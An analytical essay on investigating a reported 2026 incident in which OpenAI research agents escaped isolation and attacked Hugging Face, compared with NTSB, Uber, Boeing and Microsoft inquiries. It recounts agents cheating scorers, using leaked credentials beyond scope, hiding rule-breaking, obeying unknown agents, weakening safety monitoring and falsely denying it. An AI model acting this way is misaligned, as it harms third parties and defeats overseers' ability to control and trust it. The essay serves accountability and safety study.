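OpenAI said more as the summer went on, and some of its new information contradicted the impression it had given at first.

| Subject | July 21 | By August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A "highly isolated environment" | Agents had reached the internet in May, some through a service that OpenAI provided for browsing |
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | It found an attack on its own systems; comparing credentials with Hugging Face revealed the rest |
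| Motive | Finding solutions to the test | Also learning how to fool the scorer |
| Others affected | None mentioned | Four accounts on four other services, disclosed on July 28 |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | May 26, June 27 and July 5 |
| OpenAI's own part | Safeguards needed strengthening | Weak escalation contributed, and the incident "should never have occurred" |

Much of this is normal for an honest investigation. On July 21, OpenAI had known about its role for only one day, and it called its findings preliminary. Hugging Face's account also became fuller, and Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it changed "because the evidence changed". The same defence applies to what OpenAI later said about training in May, which took a review of old records to uncover.

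It works less well for July 5. OpenAI's security team had found a serious compromise of Artifactory 16 days before the first announcement, and had reported a flaw to JFrog, but the announcement mentioned neither. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish details that attackers could use before JFrog fixed its product. It could still have said, without technical detail, that agents had compromised the same service earlier in the month and that it had restarted the tests.

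On July 24, OpenAI promised a technical report, after AI executives had demanded details and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive said he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

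Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still left the agents' instructions out of its August report. METR and Redwood partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one weakness in its target and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other approach. The agents therefore knew the rule, and much of what they did that week was an attempt to hide that they had broken it.

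### Is "rogue" an excuse?

Nguyen and colleagues think that words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" help OpenAI. They argue that a model has no independent intent and that its outputs follow from people's decisions. An investigator who begins by asking why the model behaved as it did therefore risks "building the company's defense for it". They would rather begin with the company's decisions. Their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy classifies the event as an AI model hazard, meaning an ordinary failure of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

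They support this with a 64-day sequence of failures, from the sighting on May 26 to the last running copy on July 29. The list is useful and the missed chances are real, but it makes some of them look worse than the record does. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 19 and 20, after about 54 days. Nguyen and colleagues also list the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under June 27, but METR and Redwood counted them on a new board that agents set up in July. The responders in June may have seen far fewer agents and messages.

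Nguyen and colleagues also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings could be relevant to why warnings had no effect, but we can't infer OpenAI's reasons from the firings alone.

METR and Redwood's work shows why the model's reasoning needs an explanation too. Agents often recognized that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that its attack on Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "potentially outside intended scope", but carried on. Another stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorized, then continued when a third agent posted "GO", which it took for permission. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

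OpenAI's managers had created the same conditions for the agents that refused as for those that attacked, so a list of management failures can't fully explain the difference. It also wouldn't have revealed that some agents were willing to ruin their own tasks to help the group, or that they accepted orders from strangers. A developer needs to know these things before it lets agents work together anywhere, including for customers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to face what such behaviour implied. (The writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.)

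Relying on either explanation alone can obscure the failures that the other reveals. If OpenAI had accepted only Nguyen and colleagues' diagnosis and strictly ordered its on-call staff to stop any suspicious test, it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the research model would still have learned to cheat, and might have cheated the next time it had internet access, as models did in the British government's test in late July. If OpenAI had instead treated the incident only as misalignment and retrained the model, the same staff might again have decided to let the next model run when it did something unexpected.

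The two explanations also overlap, because a company decides how to train its model. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so it is accurate to say of that run both that the model cheated and that the company rewarded cheating.

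METR and Redwood do not excuse OpenAI, but their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour and not how OpenAI had handled the warnings. The public therefore has 91 pages from outsiders about the agents, while nearly everything it knows about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Investigators who rely on the best evidence available will learn far more about the agents than about the people in charge of them.

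### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI announced most of its repairs on August 26. The last column gives their status at that time.

| Contributing failure | Announced repair | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet through Artifactory | Remove Artifactory from the affected environment; isolate risky work more strictly | Artifactory removed; wider isolation under way |
| Many agents shared one credential | Remove it from new work | Done in early July |
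| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning in these tests | Monitor all training and tests in which strong models use tools | Required |
| Responders let the June test continue | After a severe alert, pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force |
| The May and June sightings did not reach the leaders handling the July incident | Rules for what staff must report, and to which teams | In development |
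| OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise | Rules for who can approve a restart | In development |
| OpenAI had no quick way to stop every affected test | Tools to halt tests across the company | In development |
| Training rewarded cheating | Graders that assess how a model completed a task | Being expanded |
| Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks | Rewards for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely | Being expanded |
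| Agents followed orders from unknown agents | Training to distrust unauthorized instructions | Being built |
| Agents could keep working on hopeless tasks for a very long time | None | No repair announced |
| ExploitGym included tasks that may be impossible | None for the tasks themselves | No repair announced |

This broad list covers both the staff's decisions and the model's behaviour. The network repairs were furthest along, as they were at Anthropic. Changes to who decides what were mostly still plans, although OpenAI listed many of them under "Changes made". Some items there begin with "OpenAI is developing", and the new rules for handling misbehaving models are all in the future tense.

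The two failures without a repair are connected. OpenAI found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join the message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI gave agents such large budgets because it wanted to measure the most they could do, and it may want to do so again. Teaching a model to give up would help, but OpenAI hadn't finished the training needed for that. It would have been simpler to limit the time agents could spend on unsolved tasks.

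OpenAI also didn't set a deadline for telling other companies that an agent had got into their systems. Its 30-minute notification target applies to its own staff.

The company did accept some expensive delays. It paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and postponed Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. In August, it began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout a model's training instead of relying mainly on later safeguards. thezvi called this "a very good admission and change", but doubted that OpenAI could solve the problem by treating it as ordinary engineering.

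The other companies' repairs were simpler. Hugging Face closed the two flaws, replaced its stolen credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes any day of the week. (The attack had taken place over a weekend.) JFrog released patches. Nobody has announced that the Modal customer that left its system open has repaired it.

### Did the repairs reach the causes?

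By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, before the repairs, so they can't be used to judge whether the repairs worked. The cases do show how slowly outsiders found out. The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

On September 20, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. The network had failed again despite two months of work on isolation, but the company's response had improved a great deal. In June, responders had decided not to stop one test even though agents had a way into the network, whereas in September the company stopped its most important work for 11 days.

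The models show less sign of improvement. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, which was also one of the causes it had identified in August, but said it had no satisfying explanation. This time the agents interfered with monitoring, which several of the August repairs depend on.

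In November, OpenAI announced more measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A central system, one of the tools OpenAI was still developing in August, can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This would have been useful on July 20, when staff were trying to find and stop everything at once, but it would have made no difference on June 27, because the responders did not want to stop the test.

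## How do accident investigators get past the parties' own accounts?

METR and Redwood could study only what their agreement with OpenAI covered. Official accident investigators don't depend on such agreements. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can require a company to provide records and testimony.

### How an official investigation works

According to ICAO, the only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13, the UN aviation rules that define contributing factors, is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings about blame must be separate. Courts and prosecutors can still act, but they have to do their own investigating.

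The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. A country that lost citizens can send an expert, who may visit the scene and see the facts that the lead country releases, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

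The NTSB has around 400 employees and handles roughly 2,000 aviation cases a year, plus about 500 involving roads, railways, ships and pipelines. It can't employ an expert on every machine, so it appoints companies and agencies as parties to its investigations, as NTSB's *The Party System* explains. A party supplies technical staff, such as engineers who can interpret a car's data. The Federal Aviation Administration joins every aviation case automatically, and the NTSB chooses the other parties for their expertise.

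Parties have to accept unusual conditions. They can't be represented by lawyers or insurers. The NTSB may show one party's confidential information to the others, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. In an incident involving several companies, this sharing could get around a contract that stops them from telling each other what they found. A party can use what it learns to make repairs immediately, but it can't discuss the inquiry in public. The NTSB (2024) told Boeing in a letter that only NTSB staff may release investigative information before the final report, and only verified facts.

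The NTSB's final report contains a "probable cause", a list of findings and some recommendations. Nobody can use any part of it as evidence in a civil suit for damages, though lawyers can usually still use the investigators' factual records. Like legal privilege, this rule encourages analysis, but it also lets the public read it. The NTSB tracks each recommendation by number. The Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days, but it doesn't have to agree.

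### Two companies that broke the publicity rule

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla was a party to the investigation but posted two accounts on its website and sent several statements to the media. In one statement, Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention.

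*Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla left the investigation in April to pre-empt the NTSB's plan to remove it. Tesla also accused the agency of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety".

In 2020, the NTSB concluded that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier, that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective, and that California had not replaced a crash cushion damaged 11 days earlier. Tesla had left its own failure out of its account, as the contractor had in the pharmacy case.

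On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. At a press briefing on June 25, a Boeing executive shared unpublished information and suggested possible causes. Two days later, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but could no longer question other participants at the August hearing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024).

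The NTSB particularly objected that Boeing had portrayed the inquiry as a search for whoever had worked on the door plug. Boeing said it regretted the comments and had "intended to make clear our responsibility in the accident", according to Swezey in *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can accept responsibility and still direct attention to one employee. In 2025, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, problems that identifying one worker would not have fixed.

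Losing access to an investigation is a mild punishment for a company that would rather speak publicly, and Tesla may have found it acceptable. But the NTSB could still demand evidence from both companies, and both inquiries went well beyond what the companies had said.

The publicity rule has drawbacks. It restricts candid statements as well as self-serving ones, so the public may wait more than a year for information that a company is willing to give. The NTSB also said it would give the Justice Department details of Boeing's unauthorized disclosures, because Boeing was already under criminal investigation. Those details concerned a press briefing rather than confidential interviews, but another company's engineers might still wonder how separate a safety inquiry is from a prosecution.

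### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. One employee, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was probably not at fault. Fortune (2018) reported that she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* the crash would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". A day later, she called the crash "unavoidable". The account that helped Uber most came from a public official, although she based it on video from Uber's car.

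Moir's own detectives contradicted her in June. They called the crash "entirely avoidable" and sought a manslaughter charge against the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. Bill Richardson, a retired officer, had publicly warned that the chief's remarks might steer the investigation, but the head of the officers' association said the detectives had never been at risk of that. Either way, an early public account does not always determine what investigators find. Blame had shifted from the pedestrian to the driver, but not yet to the company.

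For *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), published 20 months after the crash, NTSB investigators compared what people said with records and physical tests. The driver said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and the streaming companies' records showed a programme playing for the whole trip. Uber's video made the road look very dark, so the police drove the same car down the road at night, with NTSB investigators present, and an officer could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away.

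The car's data showed what happened in the last few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg, about 350 feet away, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system keeps changing the classification, ignores her earlier positions each time, and never predicts that she will cross |
| 1.2 | The system recognizes an emergency but holds back from braking for one second, in case of a false alarm |
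| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, but the system does not brake hard because it can no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer away |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg, but Uber had set it to switch off in automated mode because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other. In simulations of 20 ways she might have moved, the Volvo's braking prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

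The NTSB then looked at Uber's earlier decisions. About five months before the crash, Uber had replaced two-person crews with single drivers, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with someone inside.

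Despite all this, the NTSB's probable cause names only the driver, who failed to watch the road because of her phone. The NTSB then lists the contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross while impaired by drugs, and the state's weak oversight. IFALPA's complaint about the word "cause" applies here, because someone who reads only the first sentence will blame only the driver. The agency's chairman described the crash more broadly, as the last link in a long chain, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

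### What changed after the crash?

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. By then it had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away. It had also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and changed its software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. A new safety department reported separately from the engineers who developed the cars.

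Uber made these changes before the NTSB published its final findings, although investigators had been telling it about problems as they found them. The company had also commissioned an outside review. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but a good result was to be expected because Uber already knew the crash scenario when it revised the software.

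The city of Tempe made a cheaper repair by replacing the median's decorative brick path, which looked like a place to walk, with rocks.

Changes outside Uber and Tempe were harder to get. Of the six recommendations summarized in the table, two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and two to Arizona. The closing dates come from NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

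| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require safety reports from companies testing automated cars, and evaluate them | Declined in March 2020 |
| Arizona | Require a safety plan before testing, and have experts review it | No separate closing date |
| Association of state motor vehicle officials | Tell other states about the crash and urge them to review safety plans | Closed in December 2020 |
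| Uber | Finish building a safety management system | Closed in April 2024, after another company had bought the division |

NHTSA (2020) replied to the NTSB's recommendations 86 days after receiving them. It argued that developers did not yet agree on how to evaluate such reports, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve safety. The first argument had some force, since the NTSB acknowledged that there was no standard way to measure how well these systems perceive their surroundings. The second was weaker, because only 16 companies had filed a voluntary report by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

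The NTSB can close a recommendation that has not been completed. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, it listed an older recommendation about recording data from automated vehicles as closed because of "Unacceptable Action/Superseded".

The underlying problem has also persisted. The NTSB (2026) found that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free driving system contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. These were customers' cars rather than test vehicles, but the agency had been asking carmakers since 2017 to monitor drivers' attention better.

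### Moral crumple zones

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber with a crime. A year later, a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, and relatively little falls on the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea before anyone had charged the Tempe driver, drawing on earlier cases that included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

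A person can be partly at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. The Tempe driver knew the rule about phones, looked at hers 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and could probably have prevented a death. But Uber had given her the job of watching automation for rare failures, on a loop she had already driven 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB reviewed decades of research and found that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse at it as the automation improves.

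If Uber had replaced her and changed nothing else, the next driver would have had the same dull task, the same disabled braking system and supervisors who seldom checked. Someone more conscientious might have done better for a while, but the 18 drivers Uber had already caught suggest that it could not rely on drivers being conscientious.

An AI company can create the same arrangement by asking one engineer to approve thousands of an agent's actions. If one of those actions goes wrong, the logs will show that a human approved it.

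### Using CAST to find causes across organizations

The engineer Nancy Leveson designed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) so that investigations wouldn't stop at the person nearest the accident. It treats safety as a matter of control. Drivers control cars, managers control drivers, and regulators control companies. Accidents happen when these controls are missing or don't work together. The five steps of CAST, applied to the NTSB's evidence about Tempe, are as follows.

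**The first step is to define the loss and collect the facts.** The loss is Herzberg's death. The hazard is a test car approaching a person with nothing ready to stop it. The analyst lists the events and writes a question about each, without yet judging anyone. For example, "The driver wasn't looking" leads to the question "Why did nobody at Uber know that she wasn't looking?"

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. For the Tempe crash, NHTSA and Arizona are at the top, then Uber's managers, then its engineers and drivers, with the car at the bottom. Much of the information that should have travelled up this structure never did. Supervisors rarely watched the video they had, Arizona received no safety plan, and NHTSA invited reports but didn't require them. In the pharmacy case, a similar diagram would show no link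 between the developer's two warnings and the contractor.

**Step 3: Examine each part.** For every controller, the analyst asks what it did wrong and why that seemed sensible at the time.

| Controller | What went wrong | Why it may have seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Never predicted that Herzberg would cross, and delayed braking | Its design did not allow for jaywalking and guarded against false alarms |
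| Safety driver | Watched a programme on her phone | The car had handled the route many times |
| Uber's engineers | Turned off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it | The radars interfered, and they expected the driver to step in |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second person and seldom checked on the first | A new tablet had simplified the second person's work |
| Arizona | Reviewed no safety plans | It seems to have considered a person in the car sufficient protection |
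| NHTSA | Left safety reports voluntary | It saw no agreed way to judge them |

**Fourth, investigators look for problems in the structure as a whole.** The engineers were relying on an alert driver while the managers were making the driver's job harder. Each group removed a layer of protection, and each could think that the other layers were enough. A safety department might have noticed, but Uber didn't have one. The arrangement also looked safer than it was because there had been no serious crash. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Uber itself had become complacent about automation because the tests were going so well.

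The fifth step is to give each recommendation an owner and a way to check whether it works. For example, Uber's managers might be responsible for the new attention alerts, and the safety department might track how often they sound and what supervisors do about them.

CAST doesn't require the analyst to choose a main cause, so the driver's phone stays in the analysis without dominating it. However, the method can produce a long list of factors with no good way to rank them. The analyst also decides where to stop, and could reasonably have added Volvo or the city that built the brick path. Most of the evidence for CAST comes from researchers using it to reanalyse accidents. These researchers often find more factors than the original investigators did, but that doesn't prove that companies using CAST have fewer accidents.

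It also can't make up for missing evidence. Nearly every entry in the table depends on records or interviews that the NTSB had the authority to demand, and an outsider working from press statements could have completed only a few of them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft's stolen key

The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to do similar work on computer intrusions. The board brought together government officials and private security experts. Its second review covered the hackers who broke into Sitel and Okta, and its third dealt with Microsoft.

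In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read senior American officials' email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The intrusion affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Microsoft learned of it from a customer, the State Department.

On September 6, Microsoft published its explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It said that a computer crash in 2021 had left the key in a diagnostic file, that the file had ended up on a less protected network, and that the hackers had then taken over an engineer's account with access to it. Microsoft described several of its own mistakes and said it had corrected them.

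The board asked for the evidence. In November, Microsoft told the board that it had found no crash file containing the key and that its post was inaccurate. Microsoft corrected the post on March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. It still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

Microsoft had blamed itself, so this was not blame-shifting, but it shows that even a self-critical account can mislead people about repairs. For six months, customers could read that Microsoft had found the key's likely route out and closed it. If nobody knows the route, the company has to assume that other keys could get out the same way, and it needs much broader protection.

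According to the summary quoted in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024), the board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reported that the board also criticized the company's lack of transparency. In June 2024, Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

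Microsoft had already started a large security programme in November 2023, while the board was still working. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve. As a board member, he was well informed but not entirely detached. The correction to the blog post is the clearest effect of the board's questions.

The board had serious weaknesses. It could not demand documents or testimony, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation, and a company with more to hide might have refused. Its members had other jobs, some at technology companies that competed with those under review, and had to step aside when they had a conflict of interest. It was also slow. The Microsoft review was only its third since it was established in September 2021, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange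 Incident*.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's greatest weakness was that the government could easily get rid of it. Congress established the NTSB by law as an independent agency, whereas a presidential order created the review board. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the review board. The review board had been examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and had not yet published its findings.

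### Can the parties steer the inquiry?

The NTSB has more power and permanence than the board had, but it relies on companies to help explain their own products. A party's engineers can influence which tests investigators run and which explanations seem plausible. Parties may also submit proposed findings at the end of an investigation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND Corporation review of the party system, warned that companies facing large lawsuits have conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation, and called for the NTSB to use more independent experts.

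The parties to the Tempe investigation were two Volvo companies, Uber's self-driving division and Arizona's transport department. The NTSB criticized both Uber and Arizona even though they helped with the inquiry. Having several parties may protect an investigation, because each has a reason to challenge the others' explanations, but this protection is weaker if they all benefit from the same omission. Uber and Volvo, for instance, could both have preferred to talk about the driver.

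The driver and Herzberg's family were not parties to the Tempe investigation. In aviation accident investigations, pilots' unions often take part and can question an explanation that blames the crew. Nobody filled that role for the driver in Tempe, even though she had the most to lose.

Investigators need to be independent of governments as well as companies. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, says investigators get the chance to review crucial evidence because they are independent and their purpose is not to assign blame. Arizona had encouraged companies to test there, so an investigator who worked for its governor might have found it hard to criticize the state's lack of rules.

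### Just culture and its critics

A company could also use no-blame rules to escape punishment. The Tempe outcome gives this objection some support, since the driver was convicted of a crime over Herzberg's death and nobody who had designed or supervised the tests was. But the NTSB's rules did not cause that result. They did not protect the driver from prosecution or prevent the state from charging Uber, and the agency's findings are the main reason people know about the company's role.

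Inside organizations, the usual compromise is called "just culture". In the common version, based on work by the psychologist James Reason and others, managers support people who make honest mistakes and punish those who act recklessly. To tell the two apart, they can ask whether another person with similar training might have done the same thing in the same situation. Reason thought employees would not respect an organization that forgave everything.

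In *Just Culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that no action is inherently a "mistake" or "reckless". Someone has to judge it, usually a manager or prosecutor who already knows how badly things turned out. He therefore thinks it matters most who gets to make that judgment. He also recommends that an organization start by asking who was hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to provide it, instead of which rule someone broke and what punishment they deserve.

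The two versions lead to different discussions of Tempe. Under the first, streaming a television show while supervising a test car probably counts as reckless, and the driver's managers could dismiss her and close the case. Reason's comparison with other drivers complicates that judgment, because many of them had broken the phone rule. Dekker's questions start with Herzberg's family, who needed a full explanation and some assurance that Uber would change. The driver owed them an honest account, but only Uber and Arizona could make the tests safer.

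Critics worry that this approach is too lenient with people who knowingly take risks with others' lives. The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. They wrote that once a hospital has made it easy to wash hands, staff who repeatedly refuse should face penalties. Dekker replies to such criticism that people remain accountable because they have to explain what happened and help repair the harm. This can work well when everyone takes part willingly, but it gives the injured much less if the people responsible feel no obligation to act.

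The evidence is limited too. A study of a British mental health trust that adopted Dekker's approach reported lower costs and fewer staff suspensions. Dekker co-wrote the study, and it did not show that patients were safer.

Just culture was also meant for people such as nurses and pilots, who may hide mistakes because they fear losing their jobs. A large company has less to fear and far more control over the conditions in which its staff work. If OpenAI had promised not to punish the responders who let the June test continue, they might have explained their reasoning more openly. The same promise to OpenAI itself would have been harder to justify, because the company could pay for the damage and had decided what its responders were allowed to ignore.

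## What would an investigation of a shared AI incident need?

METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI is one of the few outside investigations of a serious AI incident, and OpenAI set many of its limits. METR published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, 2026. The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day covered much less than the proposal.

### What METR wanted and what OpenAI allowed

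METR proposed that independent researchers lead the investigation of serious incidents, or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would establish what the model did and whether it might behave worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

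The table compares this proposal with the OpenAI inquiry and with the agreement that Anthropic announced in September for its own four incidents.

| Term | METR's proposal | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic agreement, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree |
| Transcripts | Complete records of relevant incidents | About 1,300, plus the message board | Includes transcripts from outside the incident period |
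| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Running the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not specified |
| Causes in training | Included | Excluded | Not specified |
| The company's repairs | Included | Excluded | Not specified |

OpenAI originally planned for two days, but it invited the three investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. If they had stopped there, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used.

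OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. That period includes June 27, when responders let the test continue, but none of the seven agreed questions was about the responders. OpenAI itself added a useful question about whether the nature of the test had contributed, and METR concluded that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

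The investigators could not run the main model, so they couldn't test their explanations on it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators instead relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

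OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But those conclusions didn't cover training, where the missing context would have mattered most.

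METR also admitted that it depends on good relationships with AI companies. Its investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting it. METR stands by its findings. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already acknowledged that such relationships shaped its methods, including its offer of a "silent exit option" to participating companies.

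This is unusually candid and also the best argument for an investigator with legal powers. Even if Boeing dislikes one NTSB investigation, it can't refuse the next.

### Has access improved since?

METR's later assessments of Anthropic dealt with other questions, but they show how much the terms of access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

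In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on this kind of access but heavily redacted. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR was able to disclose the removal and to list what it could and couldn't discuss.

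Deep access therefore helps the investigator more than the reader. Outside readers can judge METR's reputation and reasoning but not the missing evidence. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism about authority is the most serious, because more staff or more social distance from Anthropic wouldn't fix it.

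### What do the laws require?

Laws in Europe and several American states require developers to report some incidents. The table covers the three sets of rules with the clearest reporting duties. The European row covers the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

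| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model's developer | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | The model's developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in an emergency |
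| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

None of these laws requires the companies in a shared incident to agree on one account. In the pharmacy case, the contractor and the software supplier would not have to report, since neither developed the model. The regulator's file would begin with the developer's statement, and the developer has the most reason to leave out its two earlier warnings.

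It is also unclear whether the developer would have to report. The European definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. Medicine that arrives two days late might not qualify unless a patient became seriously ill. The voluntary code would probably help, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

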